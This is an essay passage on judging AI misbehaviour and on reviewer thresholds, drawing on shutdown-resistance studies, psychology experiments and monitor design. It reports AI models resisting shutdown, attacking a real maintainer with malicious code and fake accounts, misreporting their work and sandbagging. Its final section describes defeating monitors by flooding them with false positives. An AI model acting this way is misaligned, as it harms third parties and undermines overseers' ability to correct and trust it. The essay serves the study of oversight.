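The 7% looks worse than it is, because a model that briefly looked through its files before complying was counted as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. But the 84% is less reassuring than it looks, because the remaining runs included attempts to remove the shutdown script's permission to run, and the warning in that version was fairly plain. So the model did interfere in some runs, and it arguably broke a rule. The evidence does not support the claim about its motive, which is a stronger claim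 than one about what it knew.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions in its follow-up, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wordings in its own setup and confirmed that they worked less well. It took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, though a more suspicious reader could say that the resistance persists despite some quite explicit orders.

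A commenter on the post objected that the model had still worked out that being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal. On this view, a clear order overrides that reasoning only in the situation the order covers. One of the researchers replied that the model's reasoning about a specific task was not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. They disagree more about what to accuse the model of than about what it did.

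The later journal version of Palisade's work, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete their task. How often they did so depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a session, than when it was in the user's message. The explanation in the title, that incomplete tasks induce the resistance, is close to Google DeepMind's.

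### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

A more serious case involved a real attack. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants.

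The act was not in doubt, and the maintainer had no part in the exercise. But the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have believed they were simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute said it was not yet sure how far the model had believed this.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this innocent explanation by changing the information the model had. During a long task, an agent periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model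 continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

If the model had attacked because of a mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. After about four edits on average, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 edits it still attacked in every run. Adding a section explicitly prohibiting the attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

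The model also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use coding assistants have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favors whatever conclusion lets the task continue. The one-sidedness of the list is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and may have been quicker to notice bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated.

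The replays make an honest mistake unlikely, but they don't prove that the model knew what it was doing at the time. It answered the direct questions in separate runs, where it had no attack to carry out. In the runs where models did attack, they mentioned possible real-world harm in their reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. This evidence fits recklessness better than knowingly causing harm.

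Overseers can also be too quick to accept an excuse. Anthropic used the word "recklessness" for similar incidents in its own evaluations, but it had first judged them more leniently. In July it described three of them as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

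The same method partly supported an innocent explanation for a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It therefore seems to have really believed that it had permission, though it was careless and almost never questioned that assumption.

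Accusations based on simulated tests are harder to judge, because the excuse that the situation wasn't real is true. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. But in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated. An accusation that it was willing to harm real people might therefore be false, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

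Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence anyway, partly because Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking a real person. This seems sensible for deciding what to investigate, but using the same rule for public accusations would condemn some models for correctly noticing that they were in a test. Similar caution applies to good results. Claude Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack, but newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and they might behave differently without that suspicion.

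### How often automated labels are wrong

Few accusations against AI systems are investigated thoroughly. Most come from a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether something went wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these labels were supported when checked again. A language model read 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 29,896 episodes of misalignment, defined as breakdowns that showed up in a developer's corrections or complaints. A second pass, also by a language model, checked whether the evidence supported each episode and kept 16,118, or 53.9%. Two experts then reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

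These figures imply that about half of the original labels were sound, or somewhat more if the second pass discarded good ones. The first model had explicit instructions to require evidence and to prefer missing an episode to inventing one.

Tang and colleagues read 100 of the extracted records and found two recurring causes of error. In the first, which they call "normative prior bias", the language model flagged agents for departing from its own standard of good behavior, even when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. In the second, "observational blind spots", the language model attributed a failure to the agent although the log lacked the information needed to tell whether the agent was at fault. For example, if a log omits the command that ran the tests, a reader might conclude that the agent lied when it reported running them.

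A language model made these errors, and the study doesn't measure how often human reviewers would make them. But a person could plausibly make both. A senior engineer with firm views on how to write code may see misconduct in a shortcut that the user was happy with, and anyone who reads a shortened transcript lacks the same information as the language model.

Even the remaining episodes are weak evidence of what the agent knew. Tang and colleagues required only that the developer push back, which developers also do when an agent makes an honest mistake. The cause was impossible to determine in 27% of all episodes and in 48% of those where the agent misreported its own work, the category closest to deception. Two researchers independently labeled 100 episodes and agreed on the form of the failure 79% of the time, but on its cause only 65%.

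Zhang applied a stricter standard to some of the same data, using automated judges that could mark a verdict as a "tough call" and were refined specifically to avoid false positives in severe cases. In the collection of sessions shared by both studies, the judges found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. Tang and colleagues counted nearly 0.8 episodes per session across all their data. The two studies define their targets too differently for a direct comparison, but either result could appear in a headline about "misaligned" coding agents. Zhang's "severe" label does not always imply intent, because serious consequences were enough for a session to receive it.

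### Who bears the cost of each error

An overseer's mistake usually costs several groups something, and the groups differ between the two kinds of mistake.

| Who pays | After a false alarm or false accusation | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Time, credibility with colleagues, standing if the accusation was public | Often nothing, unless someone traces the case back |
| The developer | Halted runs, diverted engineers, a delayed release | Repairs, legal claims and lost trust if the misbehavior comes out |
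| Users | Blocked or interrupted work | Broken code, lost data, decisions based on false reports |
| The model's training | A penalty for innocent conduct | No correction, or even a reward for misconduct |
| The public | Later access to useful systems | Harm from a system that is still running |

People tend to discover false alarms quickly because someone has a reason to contest them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts by models to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the flag is wrong, whoever was running the task has lost work and has a reason to complain. When a human reviewer made the decision, that reviewer is named in the complaint.

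A dismissed case rarely gets this kind of check. The reviewer hears nothing more about it, even if the decision was wrong. Any harm may turn up much later in someone else's system. By then several monitors, reviewers and managers may have had a chance to catch the problem, so no one person feels much of the blame.

Anthropic's recent disclosures show how long AI misbehavior can take to come to light. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in in January that was discovered only in August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and Anthropic found the missing set while assembling transcripts for METR. In October, ten weeks after its first disclosure, Anthropic reported more cases, which were milder. Among other things, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data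 that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and described them as the ones identified "to date", so there may be more. The organizations behind those websites had no part in overseeing Claude. If a reviewer had read one of these transcripts months earlier and cleared it, it's hard to see what consequences the reviewer would have faced.

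The pattern has exceptions. A miss can hurt someone at once, as when a user approves a command that deletes their files. False accusations can also do slow damage that nobody traces to its source. If training on wrong verdicts makes a model timid, for example, users notice only that it is less helpful. This is one reason to set the threshold for training separately from the one for deployment. A whole field can suffer as well. Summerfield and colleagues recount that funders abandoned ape language research after Terrace published his negative results, and the loss affected far more people than the researchers who had overclaimed.

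Still, the usual pattern gives reviewers a reason to accuse too rarely. Suppose a false accusation costs a company 10 units and a miss costs it 1,000, so the cost-ratio rule sets the threshold for accusing at about 1%. The reviewer personally bears 2 of the 10 units, in lost time and standing. The reviewer would lose 20 units if a miss were traced to them, but the company traces only one miss in ten to anyone, so the expected loss from a miss is also 2. The two errors are therefore equally bad for the reviewer, and a threshold of 50% minimizes the reviewer's own expected losses. The numbers are invented, but a gap like this can arise even when the reviewer is honest and skilled.

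Personal incentives can also encourage false accusations. A researcher may win attention with a striking report of AI scheming and lose little if it is shown to be wrong years later. Summerfield and colleagues describe reputation as one of the incentives that misled the ape researchers, and they worry about motivated reasoning among people who study AI risk.

Reviewers act on the consequences they expect, which they judge partly by what happens to other people. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher, citing a breach of confidentiality, but the researcher says it was for criticizing the company. Whichever account is right, colleagues may come to expect worse consequences for speaking up, including when they suspect an AI system of misbehaving.

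## How people's thresholds respond to costs and rarity

Reviewers who expect to suffer for a false accusation will presumably accuse less often, but only experiments can measure how much less. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run suitable experiments in which they show people ambiguous images, pay more for one correct answer than for the other, and compare the threshold people adopt with the one that would earn the most. People usually move their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough.

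### Experiments with unequal payoffs

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares for 0.3 seconds, one containing 100 dots and the other 85, and asked which had more. On some trials, one answer earned three points if correct and the other earned one. On others, both answers earned the same if correct, but people saw a message that one side was three times as likely to have more dots. Wrong answers earned nothing. In the formula for the best cutoff, either situation multiplies β by three.

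| What favored one answer | Median threshold chosen | Median best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| It paid three times as much | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| It was supposedly three times as likely | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.76 to 0.95 |

The thresholds are distances from the neutral point, in standard deviations. Participants moved their thresholds roughly a third of the way from neutral to the best threshold when the payoffs differed, and roughly three-quarters of the way when the probabilities differed. The message about probabilities was exaggerated, because the favored side had more dots on only 66% of those trials. Participants therefore moved too little given the message, but slightly too far given the real frequencies. They got no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration.

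In *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020), ten observers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right in seven sessions of 700 trials each. They received feedback after every trial, but eight of the ten still moved their thresholds too little for both payoffs and probabilities. Five of those eight did significantly worse with payoffs and one did significantly worse with probabilities, although the average difference across the group was not significant.

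Psychologists call the tendency to keep a threshold too close to the neutral point "conservatism", but it doesn't always make people reluctant to accuse. A conservative overseer will accuse too rarely when the best threshold is low and too often when it is high.

Locke and colleagues also asked observers how confident they were in each answer. A bonus for saying "left" isn't evidence that the patch tilted left, so it shouldn't affect confidence. But in the model that best fit the group, observers' confidence shifted with the payoffs as if the payoffs were evidence. This is a problem for any company that asks reviewers for a probability of misbehavior and plans to apply the cost ratio itself, because a reviewer who would be penalized for a false accusation might sincerely report a lower probability.

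### Why people move too little

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and a calculation helps distinguish them. Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 chooses between two equally common answers, one worth three points and the other worth one.

| Threshold | Points per 100 answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 138 | 69% |
| A third of the way to the best | 149 | 68% |
| Halfway to the best | 152 | 67% |
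| Best for points | 155 | 61% |

People may stop short of the best threshold because the payoff curve is flat near its peak. Someone who moves only halfway to the best threshold already earns 98% of the maximum, and a person learning by trial and error would hardly notice the missing three points. People may also stop short because they care about being right as well as about earning points. Moving the rest of the way adds three points but makes six more answers in every hundred wrong.

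People may also misjudge the probabilities and rewards themselves. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested this by having participants choose between gambles, such as a 10% chance of $50 and a 90% chance of a smaller sum. They used these choices to estimate how each person distorts probabilities and amounts of money, then calculated the best threshold for someone with those distortions. Participants' actual thresholds weren't close to that one either. A better predictor was how steeply each person's subjective expected gain rose at the neutral point. So the distortions have some effect, mainly by changing how much people think they would gain from moving their threshold.

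*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* offers further evidence that misjudged probabilities don't fully explain the error. Observers did the same task both by choosing between two answers and by setting a cutoff directly. The error was larger when they chose answers, but if misjudged probabilities were the only cause, it would have been about equally large with both methods. One possible reason for the difference is probability matching, in which people give each answer about as often as they expect it to be right. An overseer might therefore do better by setting a cutoff on a suspicion score than by deciding case by case.

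People respond less to payoffs than to probabilities, and the most convincing explanation seems to be that they want to be right. Favoring the more likely answer makes a person right more often, but favoring an answer only because it pays more makes them right less often. Zheng and colleagues also lean toward this explanation. The flat curve can't explain the gap, because a three-to-one difference gives the curve the same shape in both situations.

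People are also unwilling to ignore weak evidence. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes memory tests that gave participants almost nothing to remember, so they could have avoided the most serious errors by giving a default answer. They still made those errors at least 25% of the time on average, even when feedback admonished them after each one. Financial penalties for the errors had little effect. A reviewer with a rule such as "if in doubt, escalate" may likewise prefer to interpret a doubtful clue in the transcript rather than follow the rule.

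This matters most when costs and rarity push the cutoff in opposite directions, as in the earlier worked example, where an overseer with the best cutoff caught 84% of misbehavior. Suppose the overseer instead adjusts three-quarters of the way for rarity and a third of the way for costs. The cutoff rises from 1.0 to nearly 2.0, and the overseer catches only about 52%. These fractions come from ratios of three to one and may not hold at the example's ratios of about 100 to one, but some direct evidence supports the direction of the error. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a visual search task in which rarity affected performance more than reward did when the two conflicted, although paying more for rare targets helped people find them.

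Moving a threshold can also make judgments less consistent. Zheng and colleagues found that d′ fell when people shifted their threshold, and that in most conditions it fell more for those who shifted further. They attribute this to thresholds varying more from trial to trial when they are far from neutral. An overseer may therefore apply a very strict or very lenient standard less consistently than a moderate one.

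### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial version of airport baggage screening to show how much rarity alone can matter. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in professionals as well as volunteers, and in a range of searches, including those for letters, road hazards and tumors. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

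Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe two thresholds that may change when targets become rare. People demand more evidence before calling an item a target, and they stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell targets from other items stays about the same. Both changes could affect reviewers of long agent transcripts. After hundreds of innocent transcripts, a reviewer may need a more blatant lie before flagging anything and may skim the last few pages of each one.

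The best threshold rises as targets become rarer, so raising it isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone with a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold misses about 7% of targets. If targets then fall to 1% of cases and both errors are equally bad, the best threshold would miss about 51%, well above the 30% in Wolfe's experiment. By that standard, people again adjusted too little. The 30% miss rate is alarming because missing a bomb is so much worse than searching a bag needlessly.

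Wolfe's group and others then looked for remedies, but most failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to counter the effect by showing searchers which parts of an image they haven't looked at, filming them as they work, splitting the image in two, and making them wait before answering. None of these got rid of the effect. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

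The effect of rarity disappeared when experimenters asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. People often picked the real target, but this method flags an item in every image, including images with no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect returned. For AI oversight, this suggests that rarity might not much affect how well reviewers rank transcripts by suspiciousness, but would affect their judgments once they had to decide whether a transcript showed misbehavior.

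People find more rare targets when targets are temporarily made more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that raised detection of rare targets was interrupting the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

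Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra trials through the search. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. In one version of the experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 more images that all contained a T, and circled the T after the participant answered. This raised the share of images with a T to 25%. In this version, participants found more of the Ts in the original 250 images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They also took longer to decide that no T was present, which suggests they searched more thoroughly.

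Later experiments in the same paper make the remedy look less general. When people searched for both Ts and Os, they benefited most on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra images. Eye tracking suggested that the extra images had drawn their attention toward that letter's features without changing how many items they inspected. The benefit seemed to come from targets appearing more common, rather than from the feedback. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The benefit of seeded cases in AI oversight could also be narrow. Reviewers who see many planted examples of deleted tests may get better at noticing deleted tests but not much better at noticing other misbehavior.

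### Widening the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

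The main difference seems to be feedback. Levari's participants weren't told whether their answers were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "no" without feedback begin to doubt their idea of the target and relax it. When feedback confirms each "no", people come to expect that the next answer will be "no" too. In one series of classification experiments, researchers produced either effect just by giving or withholding feedback.

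Without feedback, though, people don't always widen the category. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study of skin lesions in which rarity made people more reluctant to apply the category when they got feedback. Without feedback, there was a weak trend in the other direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. Studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells found that withholding feedback removed the extra reluctance but didn't reliably produce the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues report the same pattern for experts and novices in the blood cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*.

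So people are most likely to widen a category when they judge one item at a time, the category has no sharp boundary, and nobody corrects them. A reviewer who decides whether transcripts are "deceptive" and gets no feedback works under these conditions. As models improve, the reviewer may start to flag exaggerations that would have seemed trivial a year earlier. If the company tracks progress by counting flags, the count could then stay constant even though the models have improved. The company could check for this by having reviewers periodically rejudge a fixed set of old transcripts.

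People are more likely to become reluctant to flag when they search for something definite and soon learn whether they were right, as when a user approves commands one by one and nearly all of them are harmless. Many reviewers get only part of this feedback, because they hear about their false alarms but seldom about their misses. Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments that tested roughly the reverse, one of them a simulated mammography task. Feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them flag more, so feedback that is mostly complaints about false alarms should make reviewers flag less.

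The effects can also outlast the conditions that caused them. In the skin lesion study, people who had just finished a block of rare targets with feedback remained more reluctant to report a target in the next block. A reviewer who moves from a well-behaved model to a worse one may keep using a threshold that suited the first.

### Radiologists with different thresholds

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so studies of professionals are useful too. Radiologists differ a lot in how often they report disease, and these differences reflect skill as well as how much each radiologist fears missing a case. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu showed the role of skill by studying pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays at American veterans' hospitals, where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Radiologists who diagnosed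 more pneumonia also tended to miss more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their thresholds.

The economists argue that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so those who read X-rays less well sensibly choose a lower threshold to avoid misses. They estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

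The cutoff formula gives the same result. Suppose 10% of 1,000 cases are bad and a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm, so β is 0.5. Two overseers differ in skill, and each uses the best cutoff for their own d′.

| | d′ = 2 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent cases flagged, of 900 | 231 | 519 |
| Bad cases missed, of 100 | 9 | 12 |

The less skilled overseer flags more than twice as many innocent cases and still misses more of the bad ones. A manager who saw only the number of flags might tell the overseer to be less suspicious, which would make the outcome worse. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu likewise found that policies to improve skill do better than uniform guidelines on when to diagnose.

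When β is above 1, the advice reverses. At a β of 10, an overseer using the best cutoff catches 44% of misbehavior if d′ is 2, but less than 4% if d′ is 1. If a false accusation is very harmful and misbehavior is rare, an overseer who can barely tell deception from error should hardly ever accuse. Reluctance may then be a reasonable response to poor evidence, and pressure to accuse more would do harm.

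Comparisons between countries seem to show the effect of costs more directly, since American doctors have more reason than British doctors to fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer. In *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom*, Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2003) looked at women aged 50 to 54 having a first screening. Two American programs recalled 12.5% and 14.4% of them for further tests, compared with 7.6% in the British program. All three programs found about six cancers per 1,000 screenings.

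Fear of lawsuits could account for this, but so could several other differences. British radiologists read many more mammograms a year, so they may be better at telling cancers from harmless findings. Two of them often read the same image, and the national program set targets for recall rates and monitored them. British women also had screenings less often, which affects how many cancers there are to find at later visits. The comparison shows that two systems can find similar numbers of cancers with very different numbers of false alarms, but not how much of that difference comes from the consequences of missing a cancer.

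### Accusing people of lying

Unlike X-rays, people are hurt by wrong accusations. The closest experiment to a real accusation is in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024). In it, 986 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their plans for the coming weekend, such as a visit to grandparents in Florida. Writers could earn £2 if a later participant believed their false statement.

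Another 2,040 people acted as judges. Each read one statement and decided whether it was true, with a £0.50 bonus for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were false, and that the writer could be sure of a bonus only if the judge didn't accuse them of lying. The researchers also trained an algorithm to detect the lies. It was right about 67% of the time, catching 81% of the lies but wrongly flagging 47% of the true statements.

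The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four conditions. In the baseline condition, judges worked without the algorithm. In the forced condition, all judges saw its prediction. In the choice condition, they could buy the prediction for £0.05. In the blocked condition, judges got the same offer, but those who accepted learned the prediction was unavailable and got their money back.

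| Condition | Judges who accused | Correct verdicts | Liars accused | Truthful writers accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.22% | 46.47% | 15.7% | 22.7% |
| Blocked | 23.14% | 48.43% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| Forced | 30.39% | 56.47% | 36.9% | 23.9% |
| Choice | 31.76% | 50.78% | 32.5% | 31.0% |

The share of liars accused comes from von Schenk and colleagues' supplement, and the share of truthful writers accused follows from the other figures. Without the algorithm, judges accused fewer than one writer in five, although they knew half the statements were lies. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from chance.

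About a third of judges asked for a prediction when they could. In the choice condition, those who got one accused 85% of the time when the algorithm predicted a lie and 6% of the time when it predicted the truth. In the forced condition, the figures were 40% and 13%. In the blocked condition, judges who asked for a prediction but didn't get one accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% of those who didn't ask. This difference was not statistically significant, which helps to rule out the idea that people who ask for predictions are simply more accusatory.

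Von Schenk and colleagues take the low baseline rate as evidence that people are reluctant to accuse others of lying. They mention the harm to the accused and the risk to an accuser who is wrong. They also cite truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious.

But a false accusation cost these judges no more than believing a lie, because either mistake lost them the £0.50. By the threshold formula, they should have accused whenever a lie was more likely than not. They also couldn't tell lies from truth, so either answer earned them £0.25 on average. A judge who felt slightly sorry for the writer, or who believed people by default, could follow that inclination without earning less on average. The 19% therefore shows that people lean toward not accusing, but not how much they would give up to avoid accusing someone.

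In the forced condition, the algorithm was right 63% of the time when it predicted a lie, so accusing was worth about £0.32 on average and believing about £0.18. About 60% of judges still didn't accuse. They may have given up the 13 or 14 pence to spare the writer, but they also didn't know how accurate the algorithm was, and many may have trusted their own judgment more. Judges who believed the algorithm outperformed them were more likely to ask for its prediction, but the guilt they said they would feel about a wrong accusation had no detectable effect on whether they asked.

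The algorithm also did more than make people more willing to accuse. In the forced condition, the share of liars accused more than doubled from the baseline, while the share of truthful writers accused hardly changed, so the extra accusations were mostly correct. In the choice condition, false accusations rose too, though some of the difference between the two conditions may be due to chance.

### Would people accuse an AI more readily?

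In all these experiments, people judged images, memories or other people. None tested whether people accuse an AI as readily as a person, or whether the cost of a wrong accusation changes how they judge an AI. The explanations for people's reluctance imply different results for such tests.

| Why people hesitate to accuse | Prediction if the accused is an AI |
|---|---|
| Concern for the accused | More accusations, unless people think the AI can suffer or its developer would lose out |
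| Fear of consequences for the accuser | More accusations if nobody would object, fewer if a developer or employer would |
| Belief by default | Little change, if people extend the same trust to fluent text from a machine |
| Wish to be right | No change, if the evidence is equally good |

The first two explanations could easily cancel out at a company that reviews its own model. An employee may feel no pity for the model but still hesitate to delay a colleague's launch. Users at home have no such colleagues, and may be quicker to call a chatbot a liar than to call a person one.

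A modified version of von Schenk's experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Two groups of judges would read the same statements, attributed to people in one group and to an AI in the other, so that the evidence was equal. The researchers would also vary whether anyone lost money after an accusation. Judges would need enough evidence to do better than chance, because otherwise hesitating to accuse would again have no downside.

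Some judges should also lose money for false accusations. Suppose a judge earns £0.50 for a correct verdict, earns nothing for a miss, and loses £1 for a false accusation. Compared with a correct verdict, a false accusation leaves the judge £1.50 worse off and a miss £0.50 worse off. The cost ratio is therefore 3:1, and the judge should accuse only when at least 75% sure. If people respond to this penalty as they do to unequal payoffs in dot-counting experiments, they will move only about a third of the way toward the 75% threshold. They might move further, because those experiments rewarded correct answers, while this one would also take money away for false accusations.

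## Judging cases that an automated monitor has flagged

Participants in most of these experiments judged every case, but reviewers at AI companies see only the few records that an automated monitor has flagged. The monitor's threshold determines how many of those records are bad, which in turn affects where the reviewers should set their own threshold.

### Two thresholds for one reviewer

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched images of baggage, 30% of which contained a knife, gun or other forbidden item. An alarm helped them, and one version of it was right 80% of the time. On average, that version marks 38 of every 100 images as dangerous, 24 of them correctly, and 62 as safe, 6 of them wrongly. The base rate of forbidden items is therefore 63% among flagged bags and about 10% among unflagged ones.

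A flag is a piece of evidence like any other. If H is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags and F is the share of innocent cases that it flags, a flag has a likelihood ratio of H/F, and the absence of one has a ratio of (1 − H)/(1 − F). Dividing the reviewer's β by these ratios gives

β for flagged cases = β × F / H

β for unflagged cases = β × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model of this kind in 1985, in *A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection*. In their model, the person uses a low cutoff for cases with an alarm and a high cutoff for cases without one.

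The best monitors in METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of labeled AI agent transcripts, caught 87% of reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way to get a good score) with a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor with this level of discrimination reads 10,000 records, 100 of them bad. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 then judges the records it flags, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the usual bell curves apply, making the monitor stricter or more lenient has these results.

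| Monitor's false alarm rate | Bad records it flags | Base rate among flagged records | Reviewer's best cutoff for them | Base rate among unflagged records | Reviewer's best cutoff for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 40% | 0.0 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 87% | 15% | 0.7 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 97% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.03% | 3.8 |

Without a monitor, the best cutoff for the same reviewer would be 2.15. A flag should lower the cutoff even when the monitor is lenient, and a reviewer who doesn't lower it loses much of the monitor's benefit. With the 5% monitor, a reviewer who reads only flagged records and uses a cutoff of 0.7 confirms 78 of the 100 bad records and makes 117 false accusations. A reviewer who keeps the cutoff at 2.15 confirms 38 and makes 8 false accusations. Counting each false alarm as 1, the total cost is about 330 for the first reviewer and 620 for the second.

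People usually adjust their thresholds too little, so reviewers probably set their cutoffs for flagged and unflagged cases too close together. They would then dismiss too many flagged cases and, if they ever read unflagged ones, accuse too often in those.

The table also assumes that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the monitor's. If the reviewer and the monitor both react to the same odd sentence, the two cutoffs should be closer together. A reviewer can reduce this dependence by looking for evidence the monitor didn't use, such as the file changes when the flag was based on a line in the AI's reasoning.

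### The cry-wolf effect

People who get a lot of false alarms may start to ignore alarms or respond to them slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some discounting is sensible, because a flag from a more lenient monitor is weaker evidence. In the table, the best cutoff for flagged records rises from 0.0 to 1.4 as the monitor becomes more lenient. Reviewers do harm when they raise their cutoff above the best value or close flags without reading them.

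Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested how false alarms and misses affect each. Their 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Frequent misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did.

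Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible midair collisions, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

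Controllers could do this because they were already watching the aircraft. A reviewer who receives a flagged transcript usually hasn't seen any of it before and may need a long time to check whether the flag is right. I expect this to make the cry-wolf effect stronger, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in people who review AI agents.

The closest evidence comes from an exercise at the AI Security Institute, in which a red team tried to hide sandbagging models from a blue team. The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. The probes worked fairly well at first, but the blue team lost confidence in them after the red team introduced distracting behaviors that caused false positives. So someone who can't avoid setting off a monitor may be able to undermine it by causing so many false alarms that people stop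 trusting it.

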